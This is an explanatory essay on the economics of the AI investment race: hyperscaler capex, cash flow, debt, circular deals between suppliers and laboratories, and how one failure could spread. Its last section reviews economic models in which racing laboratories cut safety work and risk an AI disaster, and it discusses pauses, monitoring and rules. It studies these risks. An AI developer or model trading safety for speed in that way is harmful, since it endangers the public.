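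Where one company did come to dominate, it was often because rivals made a deal. Uber was losing about $1 billion a year in China when it sold its business there to Didi in 2016 for about a fifth of the combined company. On paper, that stake was worth some $7 billion, more than Uber had lost in China. In 2018 Uber sold its South-East Asian business to Grab, again for a stake in the buyer. Singapore's competition authority found that fares there, net of discounts, rose by 10% to 15% after the deal, and it fined both companies.

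Investors' returns depended on when they bought. The venture capital firm Benchmark put about $12 million into Uber in 2011, and its stake was worth billions when Uber went public in 2019. People who bought at the public offering had gained about a third by the end of 2024, while the American stock market had roughly doubled. Lyft's shares had fallen more than 80% below their offering price by then.

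The firms' losses overstate what the race cost society, because a discount moves money from investors to passengers without using it up. Peter Cohen and colleagues, two of whom worked at Uber, estimated that each dollar Americans spent on the company's basic service in 2015 gave them about $1.60 of benefit beyond what they paid. But ride-hailing also delayed other road users. In San Francisco, traffic delays rose by 62% between 2010 and 2016, and Gregory Erhardt and colleagues estimated that they would have risen by only 22% without ride-hailing.

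A shortage of customers doesn't explain the ride-hailing companies' losses, since Uber kept growing quickly as it lost money. Cheap finance allowed the race to continue, especially after the Japanese investor SoftBank put billions into several of the competitors. But the companies spent the money on winning customers from rivals because investors expected the winner to raise prices later. The prize gap explains the spending better here than in the other two build-outs.

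### How does the AI boom compare in size?

BIS compares the AI boom with four earlier ones by showing how far investment rose from its level just before each boom.

| Boom | What BIS counts | Starting year |
|---|---|---|
| Canals | US spending on canal construction | 1835 |
| Railways | All investment in Great Britain | 1843 |
| 1920s | All US private fixed investment | 1921 |
| Dot-com | US private investment in information equipment and software | 1995 |
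| AI | Capex of the hyperscalers | 2023 |

The rows measure different things. The railway figure covers national investment, including houses, ships and factories, while the AI figure covers only a few companies at the centre of the boom. If railways made up a quarter of national investment, and railway spending rose fivefold while everything else stayed the same, national investment would only double. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $150 billion in 2023, and their 2026 guidance is nearly five times as much, but this comparison doesn't show that the AI boom is larger than the railway boom was.

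The four companies' 2026 capex equals a little over 2% of American output, and they spend some of it abroad. The British railway boom at its peak was about three times as large relative to the economy, although Goswami describes it as similar in scale by that measure.

BIS also notes that all four earlier booms ended with a fall in investment and a recession. But people remember booms largely because they ended badly, so a list of famous booms makes collapse look almost inevitable. William Goetzmann's *Bubble Investing* (2016) avoids this problem by examining every large rise in a broad set of national stock markets since 1900. After a market had doubled in value, the chance that it later lost those gains was only about 10%. This result shows how misleading the famous cases can be, although it covers share prices rather than capex, and no comparable list of investment booms seems to exist.

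### A race that paid off

Cloud computing involved heavy early spending that few people now call a boom. Amazon began renting out computing in 2006, and many investors doubted that a retailer should do this. In 2015 it published separate figures for the business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), for the first time, reporting revenue of $4.6 billion and operating profit of about $700 million for 2014. AWS's revenue is now about 40 times as large.

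Followers have also done well. Google Cloud lost about $16 billion between 2019 and 2022 while trying to catch up with Amazon and Microsoft, but it made an operating profit of $11.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. In 2021, someone could reasonably have called Google's spending a wasteful attempt to enter a market others had already won.

Cloud computing differed from the other build-outs in ways that made overinvestment less likely. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, has said AWS had no serious competition for seven years, so for much of that time the company could build at its own pace. A cloud company can also add servers a few months before it needs them, whereas a railway between two cities is nearly useless until it is finished. The market also turned out to have room for at least three large companies.

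But people remember the winners of the cloud race more easily than the losers, the opposite of what happens after a bust. HP and Verizon closed their public clouds in 2016, and Cisco followed in 2017. A full account of the race would include their losses. Part of Google Cloud's current profit also comes from the AI boom, so that part isn't independent evidence that the boom will be profitable.

### Chips, cash and customers

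AI equipment wears out or becomes obsolete much sooner than railways or fibre. Trains still run on embankments from the 1840s, and fibre can last for decades, but Alphabet estimates that its servers have a useful life of six years. If AI firms overbuilt and then failed, users would have much less time to benefit from cheap computing. Data centre buildings last longer, so they are the part most like a railway.

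A glut also ends sooner when equipment has a short life. Suppose an industry has twice the capacity it needs, demand grows by 25% a year and nobody adds capacity. If the equipment lasts for decades, demand takes about three years to catch up. If it lasts six years and firms retire a sixth of it each year, demand catches up in less than two years.

The companies paying for most AI data centres are also far richer than the railway promoters or the new fibre companies. Amazon and Microsoft could lose tens of billions of dollars on unneeded data centres and still survive on their other businesses. That makes a wave of bankruptcies less likely, but it could also prolong any overinvestment. The railway and fibre booms slowed when outside investors stopped funding them, and a company with large profits can keep building for longer without such investors. OpenAI and Anthropic still need outside funding,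 and Goswami compares them to the telecoms operators that borrowed heavily to lay fibre.

The biggest difference from fibre is that customers already use much of the capacity. Goswami reports that less than 1% of rentable space was vacant in 2024 in Northern Virginia, the largest data centre market in the United States. But rented space isn't always in use, and companies that buy their own AI chips often use well under half of the chips' capacity. Goswami also cites a forecast by the consultancy Bain that data centre capacity for running AI models will grow from 2 gigawatts in 2024 to 54 gigawatts in 2030. That is growth of 73% a year, and full data centres today are weak evidence that customers will use 27 times as much capacity.

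Fibre companies could also point to customers. In 2000 and 2001, Global Crossing and Qwest swapped network capacity with other carriers and counted some of the swaps as sales, so part of the apparent demand came from companies that were selling capacity themselves. AI companies mostly use the computing they order. But when a laboratory pays for it with money raised from investors, the order reflects those investors' expectations as well as demand from the laboratory's customers.

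## How far past revenue will investors and lenders let the race go?

Hyperscalers have so far depended less on outside investors than the fibre companies did, because advertising, software and retail have paid for most of their data centres. But in 2026 their capex overtook the cash their businesses generate, and the laboratories were already spending more than they earned. How long the race can last therefore depends increasingly on investors and lenders, who may not share the companies' expectations about AGI.

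### Which money firms spend first

Companies usually spend cash from their own operations first, because they don't have to ask anyone for it. When that runs short they borrow, and they sell new shares last. The economists Stewart Myers and Nicholas Majluf explained this order in 1984. Managers know more about their company than outsiders do, so investors suspect that a company offering new shares thinks its shares are overpriced. Lenders worry less about this, because the company owes them the same amount whatever its shares are worth.

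Of the four large spenders, only Microsoft generated enough cash from operations to cover its capex in the third quarter of 2026, according to the free cash flow figures in 第一财经's *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (2026).

| $ billion, July–September 2026 | Cash from operations | Capex paid in cash | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 42.4 | 75.9 | −33.5 |
| Alphabet | 42.3 | 51.4 | −9.1 |
| Meta | 32.8 | 34.9 | −2.1 |
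| Microsoft | 58.0 | 39.4 | 18.6 |
| Together | 175.5 | 201.6 | −26.1 |

Free cash flow for a single quarter can be misleading. Without a $5.2 billion European Union fine, Alphabet's outflow would have been under $4 billion. Microsoft's figure leaves out new finance leases, and counting them as spending would cut its free cash flow to about $13 billion. But the trend is clear over longer periods too. Amazon had a free cash outflow of $42.4 billion in the year to September, compared with an inflow of $14.8 billion the year before.

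*Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) adds Oracle to these four. In the first nine months of 2026, the five firms spent $556.9 billion on capex and took in $542.9 billion in cash from operations. This was the first time their capex had exceeded their operating cash in data going back to 2011. They funded some of this by cutting share buybacks by 83%, to $13.6 billion.

They have also raised outside money, though not always in the textbook order. Alphabet raised about $29 billion from debt and $12.4 billion from share sales, more than four times its third-quarter shortfall. Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds in October despite its positive free cash flow. Companies often raise money before they need it, while the terms are good, and when a company's shares are expensive, selling a few more may cost its owners little.

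The credit rating agency S&P forecasts negative free operating cash flow for these five firms and SpaceX in 2026 and 2027, with a recovery only by 2029, according to 界面新闻's *标普：超大规模云服务商AI基础设施投资2027年将超1.3万亿美元* (2026).

### Bonds, private credit and leases

AI firms raised $243 billion from bonds in 2025, up from $79 billion in 2023, according to *AI and the global economy* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026). They also owed about $200 billion in private credit (loans from investment funds instead of banks), or 8% of all such lending. That figure includes cloud computing and data analysis companies that may have little to do with the race. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) explains that these funds can tailor a loan to a project's risks, such as late construction or a missing grid connection, and renegotiate it more easily than bondholders could.

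Lease obligations are harder to see because some fall due only in bad times. Outside investors borrow to build a data centre, and a hyperscaler rents it. Suppose the building costs $10 billion, and the tenant may leave after four years but guarantees that the building will then be worth at least $7 billion. The guarantee costs nothing if AI does well, but if AI does badly and the building is worth only $4 billion, the tenant owes $3 billion for leaving.

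Even the rating agencies don't know how much of this debt exists. Mark Habib, who covers digital infrastructure at S&P, said it was "safe to assume" there was more than the agency could see (Jones, 2026, *Top hyperscalers likely to have more AI-linked debt than now known*). Companies don't have to report every arrangement, and S&P doesn't rate all the deals in which a hyperscaler might end up paying.

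### Why lenders are wary of a race with one winner

Debt is a poor way to pay for a winner-take-all bet. Suppose a laboratory borrows $100 billion and can repay it only if it reaches AGI first, which has a 25% chance. It would have to promise $400 billion for the lender to break even on average, and the lender would get no more than that even if winning were worth $4 trillion to the laboratory. Lenders therefore prefer borrowers who can repay no matter which laboratory wins, such as Microsoft or the owner of a building that Microsoft has leased for 15 years. Shareholders are better suited to long shots because they keep whatever is left after the company repays its debts.

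That should restrain the race, but debt encourages recklessness when lenders misjudge the risk. Suppose a company builds a $100 million data centre with $20 million of its own money and $80 million borrowed for a year at 10%. The data centre has a 40% chance of being worth $200 million and is otherwise worthless. Its average value is $80 million, so a company spending only its own money would refuse. But the borrower keeps $112 million after repaying the loan if the project succeeds, and nothing if it fails. That averages about $45 million, a gain of about $25 million on the $20 million it put in. The lender gets back an average of $35 million on its $80 million loan.

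By the end of 2025, private credit funds were charging AI firms 6.2 percentage points above the benchmark interest rate, compared with 6.1 for other borrowers. Aldasoro and colleagues contrast these similar rates with AI firms' very high share prices, and conclude that either lenders are underestimating the risk or shareholders are overestimating future profits. But both groups could be right, because a lender whose loan is secured on a useful building doesn't need AI to be extraordinarily profitable.

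Lenders have since become choosier. By October 2026, the debt of some "neoclouds", newer companies such as CoreWeave that mainly rent out AI chips, had fallen to prices that implied serious doubts about repayment. S&P had lowered Oracle's rating to BBB− in July, one step above junk. According to 鲍's *标普罕见拉响AI基建信用警报*, S&P also thinks Amazon's AA rating could come under pressure around 2027 unless its profits rise or its capex slows. Amazon could still borrow easily with a lower rating. Oracle would have more trouble, because many funds aren't allowed to hold junk bonds and would have to sell its debt. About $117 billion of Oracle's dollar bonds are in the main indices.

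### A circular deal, step by step

In February 2026, Amazon and OpenAI announced a large circular financing deal, with the supplier investing in its own customer. It works as follows:

1. Amazon agreed to buy $50 billion of OpenAI's shares, paying $15 billion at the start and the other $35 billion once OpenAI had met certain conditions.
2. OpenAI agreed to buy another $100 billion of computing from AWS over eight years, on top of a $38 billion contract from November 2025.
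3. Amazon pays for the data centres and chips, which count as capex.
4. OpenAI pays Amazon as it uses the computers. Amazon records these payments as revenue and the rest of the contract as backlog.
5. If OpenAI's shares become more valuable, Amazon's stake does too.

The new contract costs an average of $12.5 billion a year, almost as much as OpenAI's revenue in 2025. If Amazon pays the full $50 billion, the money would cover the first four years. OpenAI could therefore order far more computing than its customers were paying for at the time, but it still has to find the other $50 billion from revenue or new investors. It has also made large commitments to other suppliers, bringing its total commitments to $750 billion, compared with sales of about $50 billion a year.

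Amazon and OpenAI have since become more closely linked. In October 2026, Amazon named OpenAI among the customers that had signed new AWS agreements, and it now sells access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra through its cloud. Other deals have turned out smaller than their first announcements suggested. In September 2025, the chip maker Nvidia said it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems. In February 2026, Nvidia agreed to invest $30 billion in the same funding round as Amazon.

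OpenAI's orders are weaker evidence of demand than orders from a bank that pays from its own earnings, because up to half the money for the new contract could come from Amazon itself. Still, OpenAI does use the computers, and suppliers in many industries help customers pay.

Amazon could also lose both its $50 billion investment in OpenAI and $75 billion of expected sales if OpenAI failed after two years, having paid $25 billion under the new contract. Amazon would then have to find other customers for the data centres, perhaps when every other cloud company was looking for customers too.

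When AI companies do well, the same links make their suppliers look more profitable. Amazon, for example, recorded $53.4 billion of gains in one quarter, mostly from Anthropic. Such gains can reverse. Alphabet lost $8.7 billion on its holdings of other companies' shares in the third quarter, one reason its profit fell short of forecasts.

### How one failure could spread

*The AI investment race* finds that committing money early to gain a head start makes a bust more likely, as do debt and circular financing. Suppose one firm buys $10 billion of chips each year, while another signs a contract for three years' worth. If demand collapses after a year, the first firm can stop buying, but the second still owes $20 billion. If the second firm has also borrowed, it must pay interest while its revenue is falling.

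Forced sales make the losses worse, because AI chips are specialised and the most likely buyers are other AI firms. Suppose three cloud companies each owe $6 billion on chips that cost $10 billion. Demand weakens, and each company's chips are now worth $7 billion to a firm that can use them, so all three could still repay their loans. Then one loses its main customer and misses a payment, and its lender seizes the chips and sells them quickly. The other two companies already have more chips than they need, so the seized chips sell for only $4 billion and the lender loses $2 billion.

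The other lenders now see that each $6 billion loan is secured on chips worth $4 billion. If they refuse to renew the loans, the other two companies have to sell their chips too, which lowers the price further. If each company had owed only $3 billion, the first sale would have repaid its lender in full, and the other lenders would have had little reason to panic. This is why losses in the BIS model grow with debt.

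In the model, one firm's failure can also spread to others, especially when a few firms account for most of the financial links. AI financing is concentrated in this way, since OpenAI and Anthropic are major customers of several cloud companies. BIS also warns that the engineering and construction companies that build data centres have weaker finances than the hyperscalers. Private deals involve so little disclosure that a borrower might pledge the same asset to two lenders without either lender knowing.

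These results come from a model, and one of its conditions for a crisis is currently missing. While customers are waiting for capacity, a failed company's chips should sell for a reasonable price. A general fall in demand would be much more dangerous than the failure of one badly run company.

### Did falling share prices slow anyone down?

Alphabet's shares fell 12.6% on 29 October 2026, the day after it published its results. 第一财经 calls this the largest one-day fall since the company went public. *Google parent Alphabet suffers nearly $500B Wall Street wipeout* (Miller, 2026) links the fall to concern about AI spending. The loss in market value was more than twice Alphabet's capital spending for the whole year. Meta's shares also fell after its results, and Amazon's dropped about 7% in after-hours trading.

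Capex wasn't the only reason. Alphabet's advertising revenue was lower than investors had expected, and Amazon gave a cautious forecast for the holiday season. Microsoft spent $45 billion in the quarter and still pleased investors because its cash flow was much better than expected, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026). Investors seem to object to high spending mainly when they doubt it will pay off.

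The selling continued on 30 October, when Alphabet fell another 1.4% and Microsoft 1.6%, according to Ehsan. Investors were already selling bonds linked to the AI build-out by mid-October, although Jones reports that Habib saw no need then for S&P to change its ratings.

A lower share price takes no money from a company that doesn't need to sell shares, and it matters little to Alphabet even when Alphabet does need to sell them. Raising $12.4 billion would have taken about 38 million new shares at the price before the October fall and about 44 million at the price afterwards, still less than half a percent of the company. OpenAI expected to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026, so a change of mood among investors could hurt it much more.

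None of the four hyperscalers announced a deliberate cut with its October results. Andy Jassy kept Amazon's spending plan at $220 billion (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Microsoft lowered its guidance for the year by $5 billion, but nearly all of that reduction came from suppliers delivering capacity late, which left third-quarter spending at $45.2 billion instead of the planned figure of about $50 billion. Microsoft expects to spend more than $50 billion in the next quarter. If it had lost enthusiasm, we would expect it to cancel orders or plan lower spending for the quarters ahead.

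Tesla's cut to its 2026 capex forecast, from more than $25 billion to more than $20 billion, is harder to dismiss. But Tesla spends far less than the hyperscalers, its capex is still well above last year's, and some of the $5 billion may only have moved into 2027. The big four normally update their guidance with their results, next due in late January 2027. Those updates will be the first good test of whether the fall in share prices has changed their plans.

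Investors may also notice overspending late because of how companies calculate profit. If a company pays $60 billion for servers and expects to use them for six years, its free cash flow falls by $60 billion immediately, but its profit falls by only $10 billion a year. Mark Schilsky of JPMorgan said that investors care "so much more about EPS [earnings per share] than FCF [free cash flow]".

Rating agencies look more closely at cash and debt, but they lack the most important number, the return on AI investment. None of the six companies that S&P studied discloses it, so S&P assumes that the companies probably know what they are doing and that the investments will pay off.

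### Founders with most of the votes

Shareholders who think a company is wasting money can usually vote out its directors, or sell to a bidder who will replace them. Neither works at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls 61% of the votes with 13% of the shares. If Meta wasted $100 billion, he would bear $13 billion of the loss and the other shareholders $87 billion. Larry Page and Sergey Brin have similar protection at Alphabet if they vote together.

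A controlling founder can still respond to the share price. Meta's shares lost almost two-thirds of their value in 2022, partly because of its spending on the metaverse. Zuckerberg laid off 11,000 employees that November, and Meta spent about $28 billion on capex in 2023 after planning at least $34 billion. He had the votes to carry on, but most of his fortune was in Meta's shares, and the company paid its employees partly in shares. Lenders would have more power than shareholders over a founder who needed their money, since they can refuse to lend. Meta's shortfall of $2.1 billion in the third quarter was too small to give them much influence.

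### Investors who own all the rivals

Large index funds own shares in every listed hyperscaler, so they might want restraint. In the earlier patent race, a firm gained $30 billion by switching to a fast laboratory when its rival already had one, but the rival lost $100 billion. An investor with 5% of both firms would gain $1.5 billion on the first and lose $5 billion on the second, so it would prefer the first firm to stay slow.

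Economists disagree about whether such common ownership affects competition. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu found in 2018 that it had raised American airline fares by 3% to 7%, but later researchers disputed their result. It has not prevented a race in AI. Index fund managers earn small fees, seldom interfere with investment budgets, and could break competition law if they helped rivals coordinate. At Meta and Alphabet, the founders could outvote them or come close.

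These investors may not want much restraint anyway, because they also own the hyperscalers' suppliers and customers. If $60 of every $100 spent on chips became profit for Nvidia and other suppliers, a fund that owned the same share of all these companies would see only $40 leave its portfolio. It would also own thousands of businesses that gain from cheap AI. If the AI firms overinvest as a group, it could therefore cost the fund very little, or even benefit it.

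### Could the race reach wartime scale?

The four firms' capex guidance for 2026 equals about 2.3% of America's roughly $32 trillion GDP. As a share of GDP, that is about three times NASA's budget at the height of the Apollo programme, but a sixteenth of American military spending in the Second World War.

| Spending | Share of US GDP in the year | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| Capex of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, 2026 (worldwide) | About 2.3% | The companies and their lenders |
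| NASA, 1966 (Apollo was roughly half) | About 0.75% | Taxpayers |
| US defence, 1944 | About 37% | Taxpayers and buyers of war bonds |

Some of the 2.3% is spent abroad or on things other than AI. Aldasoro and colleagues estimated in July that investment in data centres and computing equipment factories inside the United States had reached 0.8% of GDP.

Spending could rise much further without becoming unprecedented. S&P expects its six firms to spend more than $1.3 trillion in 2027, or about 4% of GDP. Aldasoro and colleagues put American AI investment in 2025 at around 1% of GDP, and find that Japan's commercial property boom in the 1980s and Australia's later mining boom were more than five times as large relative to GDP. So private companies and lenders have paid for booms of about 5% of GDP before, but spending 10% of GDP would exceed even British railway construction at its peak.

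We can use the raffle model to estimate the prize that would justify such spending. We assume that four equal rivals compete for five years, want a return of 10% a year, and together spend three-quarters of the prize gap, as Tullock's formula predicts.

| Spending each year | In dollars | Five years' spending, valued today | Prize gap, valued today | Prize gap when someone wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
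| 5% of GDP | $1.6tn | $6.1tn | $8.1tn | $13tn |
| 10% of GDP | $3.2tn | $12.1tn | $16.2tn | $26tn |

At a 10% return, a gap of $13 trillion is worth an extra $1.3 trillion of profit every year forever, about a third of what all American companies now earn before tax. If the rivals saw only a 10% chance of a gap and expected none otherwise, the gap would have to be $130 trillion, more than the world produces in a year.

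These estimates assume that the race is the only reason to spend. If revenue from customers would cover half the spending no matter who won, the required prize gaps would be half as large. Spending of 5% of GDP is therefore much easier to imagine if AI revenue keeps growing quickly than if companies rely on the hope of coming first.

In the first nine months of 2026, the five largest hyperscalers generated cash from operations at a rate of about $725 billion a year. If that rate didn't grow, they would have to raise nearly $900 billion a year from outside to spend 5% of GDP, and nearly $2.5 trillion to spend 10%.

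Companies outside finance issued about $3 trillion of bonds worldwide in 2025, partly to replace old ones, and private credit funds manage a little over $2 trillion. Pension funds, insurers and foreign sovereign wealth funds could perhaps supply $900 billion a year if they lent less to other borrowers, whose interest rates would then rise. To supply the larger sum, they would have to lend AI firms the equivalent of more than four-fifths of the 2025 bond total every year, knowing that most of those firms would lose the race they were borrowing to compete in.

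A government could borrow that much. The United States borrowed more than 20% of GDP in each year from 1943 to 1945, and it could repay its lenders from taxes whether or not any particular weapon worked. It also rationed goods and controlled prices to free labour and materials for the war. A government that paid for AGI on this scale would probably demand a large say in who built it and who could use it, and the race would no longer be mainly commercial.

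## What does racing cost besides money, and could the firms agree to slow down?

Racing firms may also cut back on safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that an AI laboratory risks losing customers to a less careful rival if it delays a model for more testing. Even a laboratory without rivals might take too little care, because much of the harm from an unsafe model would fall on people outside the company. Economists have modelled how much a race adds to this danger and whether firms could agree to slow down. They assume a chance of disaster in order to study the firms' choices, so their figures aren't forecasts.

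### Less care for a better chance of winning

Most of these models build on *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In its model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses how careful to be, and more care slows it down. The fastest team wins, and the chance of disaster depends on how careful that team was.

Suppose two equally skilled laboratories are racing. Each can be careful, with a 5% chance of disaster if it wins, or hasty, with a 20% chance. A hasty laboratory always beats a careful one. Winning is worth $1,000 billion, losing is worth $600 billion, and a disaster leaves both with nothing. If both are careful, each expects $760 billion. If only one is hasty, it expects $800 billion. Its rival then does better to be hasty too, and each expects $640 billion.

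If losing were worth $800 billion, each laboratory would expect $855 billion if both were careful, but only $800 billion if it alone became hasty. Both could then stay careful, provided each trusted the other to do the same. The gap between the value of winning and the value of losing therefore affects safety as well as spending.

Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams and greater hostility between them can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. The danger also grows when teams know more about one another's abilities, because a team that sees a rival close behind has a strong reason to cut safety work. But each team in their model chooses only once, so none can slow down in response to a rival's restraint.

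### A fixed budget for speed and safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) is about firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety work makes a disaster less likely. If more firms share the same total resources, they put a larger share into speed.

With enough firms, each will race even though it expects a net loss from reaching AGI first. Suppose safe AGI is worth $1,000 billion to the winner, and a disaster costs every firm $800 billion, whoever causes it. With few firms and a 20% chance of disaster, reaching AGI first is worth $640 billion on average. With many firms and a 60% chance, it is worth minus $80 billion. But a firm expects to lose $480 billion if an equally careless rival gets there first, so it would still rather win. UChicago Harris (2026), where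 two of the three economists work, explains that firms may as well take part because a disaster would hurt them even if they stayed out.

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. Below the critical number of firms, it also makes a disaster less likely, because firms use some of the extra resources for safety. Above that number, it makes a disaster more likely. Restricting access to chips could therefore make a disaster more likely in a race between very few firms.

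The model shows how a race could lead firms to use their resources badly even if they had bought the right amount. It doesn't address overinvestment, because it assumes the industry's total resources are fixed.

### When would two firms stop?

Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that respond to each other. As the firms improve their technology, their profits grow, but so does the risk of a disaster that would end both businesses. Each firm decides when to stop improving its technology for good. After stopping, it still earns money from what it has built, but it loses customers if its rival continues. The risk disappears only when both have stopped.

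If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, each continues only while another year of progress would raise its profits by a larger percentage than the yearly risk of losing them.

In one of their examples, a year of progress raises profits by 30% through better products, and by another 50% through customers taken from an equally advanced rival. The yearly risk of a disaster starts at 20% and grows by about half each year. If firms couldn't take each other's customers, they would stop after about a year, when the yearly risk reached 30%. Competition for customers means they can continue for three and a half years, until it reaches 80%. The chance of a disaster before they stop is 22% in the first case and 78% in the second.

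A firm that stops first loses ground, because its rival keeps advancing until it detects that the firm has stopped. If detection is slow enough, both firms may race until disaster strikes. In one example, where an endless race would bring disaster after a year on average, detection would have to take more than 15 years for this to happen.

Distrust is a bigger obstacle. Suppose each firm fears that its rival is reckless and will never stop. In the same example, with an average detection time of two years, both firms race until disaster if each puts the chance that its rival is reasonable below about 9%. Between 9% and 17%, they might stop together or race forever. Above 17%, stopping first can be worthwhile, and an endless race between two reasonable firms becomes less likely as trust grows. These thresholds are low because racing is so dangerous in the example, with disaster arriving after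 12 months on average. If it took 20 months, both firms would race whenever they put the chance of a reasonable rival below about 38%.

Slightly faster detection can keep firms racing, even though much faster detection helps them stop. In the original example, two firms that each put that chance at 10% can stop together if detection takes two years. If it takes 15 months, each would rather keep racing until it knows the other has stopped, so neither stops. If it takes less than about 10 months, it makes sense for a firm to stop first, because a reasonable rival will soon follow.

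Some executives say they would accept a joint pause. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would support one if every competitor joined. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

Firms might find it easier to pause than to stop forever. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the same two economists, firms can pause and restart while safety research advances at a steady rate. A firm that gets too far ahead of safety research can wait for it, or for its rival, to catch up.

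Suppose each firm's profits grow by 10% a year when both advance at full speed, and safety research advances half as fast. Keeping pace with safety research then lowers each firm's profit growth by 5 percentage points. If racing adds a yearly risk of less than 5%, both firms do better by racing. Above 5%, both would do better by keeping pace with safety research, but each may still race because it expects the other to. A firm will slow down while its rival races only if the risk is high enough.

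Hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices. But the firms in this model care only about their own profits. If they also counted the harm a disaster would do to everyone else, they would have more reason to slow down.

### Why a race might take 18 months instead of 69

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan estimates how much faster laboratories would go when competing than under a common rule. The model covers the period from when AI can automate the engineering work in AI research to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three laboratories chooses what share of its computers to use for making AI more capable. Slowing down gives safety research more time.

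When the laboratories race, they use half of their computers for this research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of disaster. Under a shared rule that maximises their combined payoff, they use 0.06% of their computers for it, which is almost a complete pause. They then finish in 69 months, with a 6% chance of disaster.

To separate the effect of the contest from that of the shared danger, Gan calculates how much a month's delay must reduce total risk over the whole period for a laboratory to accept it. Gan measures total risk as cumulative hazard, which adds up the risk in each month.

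| Who decides, and why | Reduction in hazard needed to accept a month's delay |
|---|---|
| All three together, under a common rule | 0.25 percentage points |
| Each alone, with no advantage from being faster | 0.75 points |
| Each alone, competing to be first | 8.3 points |

Under a common rule, delay only postpones the payoff. A laboratory that decides alone counts only a third of the danger it creates, so it needs three times the reduction in danger to justify waiting. The remaining 7.5 points or so come from its desire to beat its rivals.

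The contest's share of the extra disaster risk is harder to determine because the contest and the laboratories' failure to count all the danger they create strengthen each other. The share therefore depends on which cause we remove first. If speed no longer helped a laboratory win, the chance of disaster would fall from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement from a common rule. If each laboratory first had to count all the danger it created, the chance would fall from 75% to 33%, and removing the contest would then account for only the remaining 39% of the improvement. The average of the two shares is 65%, or 44% if we assume that racing carries a 25% chance of disaster instead of 75%.

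Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing laboratories would use half their computers for research. Gan then set the strength of the contest to make that choice worthwhile, rather than measuring it. In the fitted model, a one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds of winning against a rival by 2.5. With a contest half as strong, the race would take 29 months. The model therefore shows what could explain such a fast race, but it isn't evidence that AI firms are in one.

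### Which remedies would help most?

The same model gives a rough comparison of several remedies.

| Change | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| None: three laboratories race | 75% |
| One laboratory slows to the common pace and its rivals respond | 57% |
| All raise safety's share of their computers from 5% to 25%, but still race | 54% |
| Two laboratories race instead of three | 53% |
| The contest is half as strong | 49% |
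| A common rule delays completion by at most 12 months | 47% |
| A common rule has no limit on delay | 6% |
| All laboratories share their findings immediately | 6% |

A rule that binds everyone works far better than restraint by one firm. When one laboratory almost stops its research, the others cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. UChicago Harris expects rivals to slow down if a firm can credibly commit to a safer pace, but in Gan's model a small cut by one laboratory has almost no effect on the others, and could even make them speed up if the prize were smaller. A common rule must be enforceable, because each laboratory would gain by breaking it.

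Better monitoring could make a rule enforceable, but its effect depends on what firms learn about each other. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, information about rivals' abilities makes a close race more dangerous, while in Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms need to know whether a rival has stopped. Ideally, an outside inspector could check whether a laboratory was keeping to an agreement without telling its competitors how advanced its AI systems were.

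Anthropic proposed some suitable measures in September 2026. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tracks how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computers among uses. An inspector would need the last of these to enforce a limit on research. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to what its own risk assessors have.

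Besides ending the contest, sharing findings would make each laboratory consider all the danger from its research, because that research would advance everybody's AI models. But firms would have to publish everything immediately, since any delay would restore part of the head start. Laboratories abroad could also use the findings. Firms would also have much less reason to pay for research if they couldn't profit from it. The model leaves out this problem because it fixes how many computers each laboratory has.

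With fewer firms, each has fewer rivals to beat. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation or a cautious public AI project can improve welfare in some circumstances. But consolidation might also raise prices for customers, and it would give a few companies more control over a powerful technology.

A smaller gap between what the winner and the losers receive would reduce both the danger and the spending. In Tullock's contest, halving the gap halves what rivals spend. To narrow it, a government could tax the winner's gains more heavily, or firms could own shares in their rivals, as Amazon and Google do in Anthropic. A firm that received part of the winner's profit would have less reason to cut safety work in order to win.

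### Could competitors legally agree to slow down?

American and European competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit output, and it can also forbid agreements not to improve their products. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a combined €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

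Regulators have good reason to suspect a pact between AI firms to slow down, because firms that are jointly overinvesting would gain from one even if AI were perfectly safe. The four firms sharing a market in the earlier example could raise their combined profit from $175 billion to $400 billion by agreeing to invest $400 billion instead of $1,225 billion. Customers would lose $600 billion. We can't tell from a company's support for slowing down whether it wants safer AI or lower costs.

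An agreement that limited only research might do customers less harm. Laboratories could use the freed computers to serve customers, which might lower prices at first, but customers would wait longer for better models. Gan notes that, under American guidance, officials weigh the benefits and harms of qualifying joint research and standard-setting instead of treating them as automatically illegal. Gan also suggests separating safety and research standards from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't argue that exempting those standards from competition law would be harmless.

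A law requiring every firm to slow down would avoid most of this difficulty, and American firms can generally lobby for one together. UChicago Harris points out that firms might support such a law out of self-interest, since it would relieve the pressure to keep up. According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, critics of government intervention warn that it could mainly protect established companies and their profits.

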